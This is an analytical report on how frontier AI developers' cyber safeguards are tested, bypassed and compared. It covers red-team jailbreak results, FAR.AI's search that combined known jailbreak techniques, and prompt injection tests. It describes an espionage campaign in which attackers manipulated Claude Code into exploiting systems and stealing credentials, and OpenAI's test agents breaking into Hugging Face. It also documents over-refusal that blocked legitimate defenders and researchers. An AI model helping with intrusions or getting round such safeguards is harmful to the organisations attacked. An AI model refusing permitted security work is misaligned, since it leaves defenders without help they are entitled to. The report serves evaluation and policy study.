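Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and it expects someone to eventually find a universal one for Fable 5. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to develop, leaving only narrow ones easy, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It gives this as its reason for keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days.

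### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's best-known robustness figure comes from a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts. Automated attackers wrote the prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI then ran them on several models without the product's classifiers. OpenAI reports these refusal rates:

| Model | Attacks refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
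| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The intervals for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are far apart, so chance does not explain the gap. The choice of prompts explains some of it, because a test built from prompts that older models failed makes a newer model look better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected low scores from the older models for this reason, and that those scores do not represent performance in ordinary use.

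OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks. This makes the published 91.5% more convincing, though it combines both halves.

A model can also get a high refusal rate by refusing too much, since one that refused every request would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, scored higher than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

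Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one prompt will often resist similar ones. But a persistent attacker can still have a good chance of succeeding against a model with a high refusal rate.

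In OpenAI's multi-turn test, automated attackers can probe the model, read its answers and change their approach as the conversation goes on. They get a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that differed considerably from those in its training, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks it was trained on. This test, too, left out the classifiers.

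OpenAI separately tested the complete system by replaying old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was presumably included, because OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it retests everything from previous testing periods.

Searches for new methods found more jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and continued testing them. Its red-teamers had a large advantage over outsiders because they could often read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. They also had far more computing power than most attackers. One part of the work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one A100 chip for almost 23 years, counting only the computing for the model under attack.

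Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra before launch. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users do not get. None found a qualifying jailbreak, defined as a method that gets the system to do things OpenAI's policies forbid without making the model much worse at them. The second condition is sensible because some jailbreaks degrade a model's performance so badly that its exploits no longer work. It also means the firms may have found minor jailbreaks that OpenAI did not count.

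These results suggest that most of Astra's improvement came from the model and the newer probes. In OpenAI's own tests, the slower monitor that reviews suspicious exchanges performed about as well on Astra as on GPT-5.5.

### Outside tests since September

There is no detailed, independent public test of the cyber safeguards on Astra, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or Gemini. As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts includes one on Astra from September, but that post covers attacks the model launched without being instructed to. AISI helped test Fable 5 without publishing a separate post about it, so private tests of the newer models may well exist.

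Two outside groups tested Astra with its safeguards on, but neither result concerns cyber misuse. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that somebody else's agent will read. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The user is the victim in prompt injection, so this result is only weak evidence of whether Astra would help a malicious user.

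The closest public figure for how well Opus 5.5's safeguards resist deliberate attack comes from Anthropic's October trial, in which the classifiers stopped all 50 attack attempts made without verified access. Anthropic designed that trial to compare access tiers, not to test whether a determined attacker could get past the classifiers. Outsiders helped test Fable 5.1, but Anthropic published the conclusion. The refusals reported for Gemini 4 Argon come from Google's internal evaluations.

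### Why the figures do not rank the developers

The tests differ in almost everything that affects the result:

| Test | Who ran it | What they attacked | Access and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Safeguards for public use | Expert team; six hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 bounty | Outside researchers, for Anthropic | Fable 5's safeguards | About 1,000 hours; 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
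| Fable 5 automated attack | Anthropic | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns, with retries | 5.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Astra fixed prompts | OpenAI | Model without classifiers | Prompts aimed at earlier GPT models | 91.5% refused |
| Astra multi-turn attack | OpenAI | Model without classifiers | Adaptive attackers; repeated attempts | Better than earlier models |
| Astra automated red-teaming | OpenAI | Model and safeguards | Private reasoning and internal rules; over 200,000 GPU-hours | New jailbreaks, then countermeasures |
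| Astra external red-teaming | Four private organisations | Model and safeguards | Feedback from each layer | No qualifying jailbreak |

The tests behind Astra's 8.5% failure rate and Fable 5's 5.4% differ too much to show which is safer. Astra's rate may overstate the risk, because its classifiers might have stopped many of the attacks that got past the model in OpenAI's test. But it may also understate the risk, because OpenAI's fixed prompts could not adapt to Astra, while Anthropic's attacker could keep trying. Nobody has published enough to work out which difference matters more.

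Hours of testing are just as hard to compare. Bounty participants of mixed ability may try the same failed idea hundreds of times in a thousand hours, whereas a team of specialists can build on what it learned in the previous hour. OpenAI's testers also learned which layer had stopped them, so an hour of their work probably achieved as much as several hours of an ordinary user's. A fair comparison would need the same team to attack both systems with the same access and time limit.

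OpenAI and Anthropic also define a "universal" jailbreak differently. AISI's method worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's set, but OpenAI's definition only requires that a jailbreak can succeed across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Anthropic requires it to unblock an entire class of harmful behaviour. A method that worked on seven out of ten kinds of attack would probably be universal under OpenAI's definition, while Anthropic might call it a collection of narrow jailbreaks.

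People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic treats a jailbreak that reaches only into its safety margin as minor, but someone who judges a filter by whether it blocks what it is supposed to would call that a failure.

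Jailbreaks are only one way around the safeguards. OpenAI lists stolen trusted accounts and attacks split across several sessions or accounts as threats to Astra, but the refusal rates above do not measure resistance to either.

### Misuse in the field

In the most serious documented case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, state-sponsored attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to infiltrate targets around the world. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Claude ran commands, exploited flaws, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, while people stepped in only at a few key moments. The safeguards of the time evidently did not stop Claude from doing much of this work before Anthropic intervened.

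The same analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others too, but chose these because they had enough detail to study. It compared the attackers' behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intrusion techniques.

Anthropic found that 560 of these accounts (67.3%) used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, as attackers used Claude more for work inside victims' networks.

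Claude also seems to have narrowed the gap between amateurs and experts. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a security team can no longer infer much about an attacker from the number of techniques used. The espionage campaign used 30 techniques, comparable to many medium-risk cases, yet Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score of 100. The most dangerous attackers stood out because they had built software around Claude that linked the stages of an attack with little human help. A filter that checks one request at a time could easily miss this.

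All of these accounts predate Fable 5, so they are not evidence about its classifiers. Anthropic says the findings helped it design the cyber safeguards on its most capable models. Those safeguards are meant to block activities such as malware development and large-scale data theft.

A later Anthropic report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case and strengthened its safeguards.

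This is mildly encouraging, but Fable was available to the public for only about two of the nine months. Attackers may also have preferred models with looser safeguards, in which case Fable's restrictions worked but the attackers still got help from other Claude models.

OpenAI also publishes threat reports, and it uses conversations from its investigations to test whether Astra's monitors catch similar activity. Like Anthropic's reports, OpenAI's cover only the misuse that the company found and chose to disclose.

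### What bans reveal about undetected misuse

The number of banned accounts depends on how many people misuse a model and on how many of them the developer catches. Suppose 1,000 attackers use one company's models and 8,000 use another's, and each company bans 800 accounts. The first has caught 80% of its attackers and the second 10%, but their public reports could look identical. So a rising number of bans can mean more attacks, better detection or both.

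The percentages for Anthropic's 832 accounts have the same weakness. The rise in higher-risk accounts from 33% to 56% may have happened because attackers became more dangerous, or because Anthropic's investigators got better at recognising serious cases or recorded them in more detail.

Detected cases probably overrepresent clumsy attackers. Developers will quickly detect someone who uses one account to request ransomware, but a more careful attacker may divide the work between several accounts and developers, and run the most suspicious steps on their own computer with an open model. Developers should therefore be cautious about using detected cases to estimate how capable undetected attackers are.

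Documented misuse proves that certain attacks are possible. The espionage campaign showed that attackers could get Claude to do most of the work of an intrusion, regardless of what refusal tests at the time had suggested. The lack of documented misuse of Astra or Fable is much weaker evidence that their safeguards hold. For example, Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards "generally effective" in August 2025, three months before it disclosed the campaign.

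A developer could roughly estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding it, such as log reviews and reports from victims. Suppose log reviews find 100 abusive accounts and victims' reports lead to 80, with 40 accounts appearing in both groups. The log reviews caught half of the accounts that victims reported, so if they catch half of all abusive accounts, there are about 200 in total, and neither method found 60 of them. The true number would be higher if attackers who know how to avoid log reviews are also good at hiding from their victims.

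## What do the safeguards cost legitimate users and defenders?

Cyber safeguards rarely affect most users, but they often affect people who do security work without vetted access. In July 2026, commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face's security team investigate a break-in. Imprecise classifiers cause some of these problems, but even with a very accurate classifier, most of the people flagged would be innocent because so few users are attackers.

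### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier flags 99% of the malicious sessions and 2% of the rest. That produces 990 correct flags and 199,980 false ones, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. These numbers are invented, but any filter for rare events has the same problem.

Catching more attackers hardly helps. A classifier that caught 99.9% of the malicious sessions would add only nine correct flags. Reducing the false-positive rate makes a much bigger difference:

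| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 990 | 199,980 | About 1 in 200 |
| 0.2% | 990 | 19,998 | About 1 in 21 |
| 0.02% | 990 | About 2,000 | About 1 in 3 |

A developer can get from the first row to roughly the second by checking every flag again, provided the second check clears nine out of ten false alarms and keeps nearly all the correct flags. Claude Opus 5 has such a check. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the model's internal calculations on every request, and a second model judges whatever the probe flags. OpenAI's monitors also work in two stages.

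Two hundred false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable if the wrongly flagged user only gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, but it is far too many if flagged users are banned.

The average also doesn't show how the false alarms are distributed among users. Suppose 400,000 of the 10 million sessions involve security work, and half the false alarms in the first row occur in those sessions. The classifier would then interrupt a quarter of security sessions but only about 1% of the others.

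### What developers report and what users see

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. A session with one fallback counts the same as a session with twenty, and the figure doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. Anthropic has since announced large reductions in blocks, but it gave them as percentages of earlier totals, so a new session rate can't be calculated from them.

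Some users face far more interruptions than average. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusal rates well above 5% for ordinary medical exam questions and standard cases of metabolic disease. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals.

The same is true of programming. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each model made 801 attempts across three levels of workplace security restrictions. Fable 5 handed at least one request to Opus 4.8 in 27.6% of its attempts. Anthropic reported 20.9% for the same benchmark, more than four times its session average. The classifier that Anthropic added on 1 July, which flags more routine coding, may explain some of the difference, but the test conditions also differed.

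Besides these fallbacks, five of the models had requests refused outright:

| Model | Attempts with a refusal, out of 801 | Attempts the refusal ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI's coding tool reconnected and tried again after a flag, so Sol still completed 25 of its 43 flagged attempts, and 23 of those passed the benchmark's tests. By contrast, every refusal by a Claude model ended the attempt. OpenAI's filter was inconsistent, stopping some attempts at a task while letting identical ones through.

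Refusals had a small overall effect, lowering each model's success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points without the added workplace restrictions. But all 98 affected attempts came from 16 tasks, including 18 from a single security-themed task. Some of the other tasks had nothing to do with security, such as a protein-design task that only Claude models refused.

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra's safeguards would probably cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, but it gave no figures. Axios had already reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models generally.

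A few false alarms are hard to explain. Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists his complaint among many similar bug reports. That greeting could not have justified the switch, so the cause was presumably a fault or some other input to the classifier.

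### Studies of refused security work

In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark introduced a "false refusal rate" for cybersecurity, measured with synthetic challenges. Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 included a similar measure.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

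The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none of those about reading logs. They also refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these claims and sent the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. There is good reason not to trust an unsupported claim of authorisation, since attackers make the same one, but it is perverse to refuse honest users more often because they explained themselves.

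These percentages probably overstate outright refusal, because Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic answers. The models date from 2024, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the study is unreviewed and does not show how often models refuse defenders in general.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested whether models would refuse harmless work that looked dangerous. They built dummy websites with deliberate flaws, put them behind the addresses of real sites, and asked eight models to test them. Each model had five attempts at each of 20 challenges:

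| Model | Harmless tests refused |
|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% |

A low refusal rate did not always make a model useful. Nemotron refused least but could rarely complete the challenges, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a low refusal rate and could complete them. The refusals were more reasonable than they appear in the table, because the addresses belonged to organisations such as hospitals and power companies. Jones and colleagues argue that a model should check what is running at an address before deciding whether to refuse.

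Models may rarely refuse when nothing suggests a real target. In *PentestEval* (2025), models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o refused in only six of 648 attempts to write or revise exploits.

Newer Claude models are much more restrictive. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents looked for vulnerabilities and tried to prove them with exploits. Anthropic's filters blocked at least one step in 24 of 96 runs with Opus 4.8 (25.0%) and 42 of 99 with Opus 5 (42.4%). The researchers found no such blocks in any of the 86 runs with GPT-5.5, 91 with GPT-5.6 Sol or 99 with the open model GLM-5.2.

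Most of Anthropic's blocks here were probably deliberate, since its rules for unvetted users prohibit exploit writing. They still delayed legitimate researchers, though a block did not always end the run. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is surprising, because in OpenAI's own tests the model completed almost no advanced offensive requests with its standard safeguards. The OpenAI models ran in a different coding tool from the Claude models, which makes the comparison less reliable.

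Refusals are also easy to miscount. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The figure was withdrawn because it included failures caused by overloaded Anthropic servers.

Safeguards can interfere with research that tests them. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) set out to measure how several models responded to 500 harmful cyber requests, but Anthropic suspended the account used for Fable 5 before the test was finished. The suspension was understandable, because the requests were harmful by design. As a result, the paper has results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 but not for Fable 5.

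For the newest models, the closest evidence comes from office work. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of tasks, such as approving a payment. Company records permitted the action in one version and prohibited it in the other, and the request was often worded identically in both. GPT-6 Astra avoided prohibited actions in 99.1% of runs but left 15.8% of permitted tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided prohibited actions in 96.3% of runs and left 7.3% of permitted tasks unfinished.

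The results suggest that models can often tell authorised requests from identical unauthorised ones when they can look up who is authorised. A classifier usually has no such records for an unvetted user. The results don't measure how often cyber safeguards fail, and a model can leave a task unfinished for many reasons.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes first-hand how safeguards can obstruct defenders. The intruders, later identified as OpenAI's test agents, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The security team wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys.

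The team had to show the models the attackers' commands and exploit code. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that no stolen credentials left the company.

Hugging Face did not name the providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models involved as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, the blocks were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own standards, which classed reverse-engineering malware as benign. The classifiers may have misclassified a log full of exploit code as an attack.

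OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber and was helping its teams use OpenAI's models for defence. It encouraged other defenders to apply. Admission would not have removed a block imposed by Anthropic. Three weeks later, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which covers incident response. It is unclear whether the incident prompted that change.

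In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, two security chiefs criticised the safeguards. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security pointed out that the defenders had usage restrictions while the attacking agent had none. This was partly because the circumstances were unusual. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its agents for a test, while Hugging Face was using models with the safeguards meant for customers.

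OpenAI had been vetting defenders since February, so Diana Kelley of Noma Security overstated the problem when she said no frontier developer offered legitimate responders a verified way around the restrictions. But a team that first applies during an attack may get access too late.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders needed tools that would examine malicious code and not flag their accounts during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He has an interest in arguing this because his company's business depends on open models, but the experience he described was real.

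David Sacks, who had defended the export controls on Fable 5 in June, argued after the incident that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle easily. His argument is persuasive for log analysis, which GLM-5.2 did well enough, but not for exploits that only the strongest models can write.

Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

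### Was releasing sooner worth the cost?

Anthropic expected many of these complaints. When Fable 5 launched, Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product leader, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that it would block some harmless requests at first, and said the company was already working on improvements. Anthropic defends this initial overblocking, as it does with its biology filter, by saying it allowed the company to release Fable's other abilities sooner.

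Compared with a delayed release, a fallback takes very little away from a defender. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, the maintainer of the faulty image program could have used Opus 4.8 for everything. With the early release, the maintainer could use Fable for ordinary programming and still get Opus 4.8's answers to many of the blocked security questions.

This defence is weaker when a safeguard stops the work instead of passing it to another model. Opus 5's refusals ended every affected attempt on Terminal-Bench, and OpenAI's newer models withhold the answer. A new model can also be less helpful than the one it replaces. A security researcher who switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would have had more runs interrupted on MobileCybench.

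Anthropic also had an option besides delaying the release. It could have let individual researchers apply for Mythos when it launched Fable 5 in June, instead of waiting until October, though vetting so many people quickly would also have carried risk. Programmers and scientists got most of the benefit of the early release, while defenders without vetted access bore much of the burden.

By December, the safeguards had become less of a burden for those who apply for access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is fast enough for planned work but slow for a break-in, when a team may need help within hours. A school or small hospital facing its first attack is unlikely to have applied in advance, and it probably has no hardware ready to run a capable open model either.

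## How can the regimes be measured and compared?

Testers could compare safeguard regimes most directly by sending the same tasks through the same kinds of account to each developer's product and recording the results. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the cyber safeguards in use in December 2026. Existing comparisons cover developers' written policies or how hard their safeguards are to break. Separate scales rate individual jailbreaks.

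### Comparing written policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for nine elements in each policy. All twelve companies describe measures to limit misuse of released models. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions under which they would stop a planned release.

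These counts show which subjects a company has addressed, but not how strictly. METR lists cyber operations among the threats that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies cover, but only OpenAI had set formal cyber thresholds. Every policy includes misuse safeguards, so their presence cannot distinguish a strong regime from a weak one. METR also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

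The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index. The grades rely partly on a survey of the companies, which includes the questions about emergency rollback described earlier. A survey can reveal procedures that a company has never published, but outsiders often cannot check the answers. A company's overall grade depends on much besides cybersecurity, so it's a poor guide to cyber safeguards.

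Written rules are still worth comparing because testers need them to recognise mistakes. If Fable 5 blocks a request to reverse-engineer malware, the block is probably an error under Anthropic's published categories. The same block on Astra is harder to interpret because OpenAI has published fewer examples. Users can also hold a developer to a published commitment later, whereas a test shows only what a filter did on one day.

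### Testing safeguards in use

The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations recommends no single test. It describes how developers test each safeguard alone to help locate weaknesses, then test all the safeguards together, which can reveal failures that appear only in combination. Many developers err on the side of caution by giving their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. This makes sense when deciding whether to release a model, but it makes developers harder to compare because each gives its testers different levels of access.

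AISI has also published guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards. Such documents help developers plan their tests, but buyers and regulators need the results to compare products.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, which announced its results on 29 July in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026). FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models, using harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one domain.

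| Model | Universal jailbreaks | Found by random search alone | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | 63 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | 18 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

For cyber requests alone, a universal jailbreak of Grok cost only $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

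FAR.AI's results are a much better basis for comparison than the developers' own red-team figures, because FAR.AI tested all four models with the same method. It is also useful to measure the effort needed to break each system, because a 95% refusal rate could describe a system that anyone can break in an afternoon or one that takes a specialist team months.

The zeros show only that FAR.AI's particular search, which combined known techniques, failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that another jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The table does not show how often each model refuses legitimate work. FAR.AI ran its test before Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon came out.

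Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark gives each model one score for helping with harmful requests and another for refusing harmless ones. It pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a similar harmless one, so testers can see if a developer has reduced harmful help by refusing more of everything. *Fortress* has no cybersecurity section, but testers could use the same method for cyber requests.

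### Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after the dispute over Fable 5, during which the company and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon finding was. Two weeks after the suspension, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the finding's exact severity was still contested.

The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

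- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the few useful answers from many bad ones.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
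- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work and that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores 0.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a textbook case of SQL injection, a common attack on website databases, rates CJS-0 because tutorials already explain it.

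The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic's possible reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous on its own, such as a serious new flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon. Not allowing the level to be lowered makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding. But the developer can still influence the original scores. Capability gain matters most, and if its score is zero, the assessment stops at CJS-0.

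Adding the scores can also produce odd rankings. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public prompt that gives slight help with many attacks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that lets experts find one class of severe flaw that no other tool can might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A state-backed hacking group would probably prefer the secret technique. The assessor could raise its level, but that level would then depend largely on the assessor's judgement instead of the formula.

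### Why the same jailbreak can get a different score later

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example described earlier. A jailbreak that made a model find that flaw in December 2021 would have received a more serious rating. Today the same jailbreak rates CJS-0 because its capability gain has fallen to zero, although the model does the same thing.

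The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the same point about abilities in general, since what counts as advanced today may become routine defensive practice. The Forum's earlier *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) left open how to choose the baseline.

A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. Otherwise, if two careful assessors gave the same jailbreak different levels, readers couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the jailbreak or used different baselines.

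The scale would probably not have settled the June dispute at the time. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the Amazon finding would rate CJS-0, but nobody had run them when the government acted. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have known which comparison to run.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* calls Anthropic's July proposal strikingly similar. The Forum also uses four axes. It scores each from 0 to 3 and groups them into severity and likelihood. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope only if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign.

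The Forum gives capability gain more influence over the result by using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. This should prevent a nearly useless jailbreak from getting a high rating just because it is public and easy to use. The baseline still changes over time, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. The Forum says developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies.

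The major developers have been involved with the framework, but this does not mean they have adopted it. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners on Anthropic's draft. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then. It is unclear whether any member already uses it to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak.

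### Objections to a common scale

Both versions resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports a shared scale but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. For years, American agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score, which does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The government has since replaced that approach with one that considers such factors.

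Jailbreak ratings have the same gap, because a developer can rate a technique but only the company using the model knows what the model is connected to. The newsletter's example is a technique that works on both a customer service chatbot and an agent with access to a company's production systems. It could do far more damage through the agent.

Resilient Cyber also objects to letting AI companies maintain a scale that rates their own products. It would prefer an organisation such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* likewise presents the draft as part of a bid to set rules for the whole industry.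 The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic's scale would have rated as minor the finding that took its own product off the market. An independent assessor could address much of this concern by using the same axes and running the comparisons.

Rival scales may also measure different things. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The score rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects, the range of subjects it works on and the danger of the output. Anthropic's scale has no axis for the number of vendors. A technique that works on every major model but produces only familiar malware could score high on 0DIN's scale and get CJS-0 on Anthropic's.

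None of these scales can rank safeguard regimes by itself. A developer that pays well for reports and reads them promptly may record more serious jailbreaks than one that discourages testing. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need effective ways to report what they find, and without such channels a short list of known jailbreaks could simply mean that findings aren't reaching the developer.

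### A direct test

A fair comparison would start with a fixed set of tasks sorted by risk. The eight tasks compared earlier could form the core, with several versions of each. An independent panel should sort the tasks, because the developers classify some of them differently and using one developer's categories would favour that developer.

Testers would follow *Fortress* and pair each harmful task with a legitimate one. In cybersecurity, the two requests might have the same wording and differ only in the surrounding files. The project's records would show in one version that the user maintains the image program, and in the other that it belongs to a company that has not agreed to a test.

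Testers would send every task from a new account, an account with months of ordinary use, and an account that the developer has vetted, using both the chat product and the API. The same organisation should apply to each vetting programme and record how long approval takes. All targets should be copies that the testers own, on an isolated network, so that a successful exploit harms nobody.

They would then assign each run one of five outcomes:

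| Outcome | How testers recognise it | What else they record |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The requested model replies | Whether the answer works |
| Fallback | A notice or log entry names another model | Whether that model's answer works, and how long the switch lasts |
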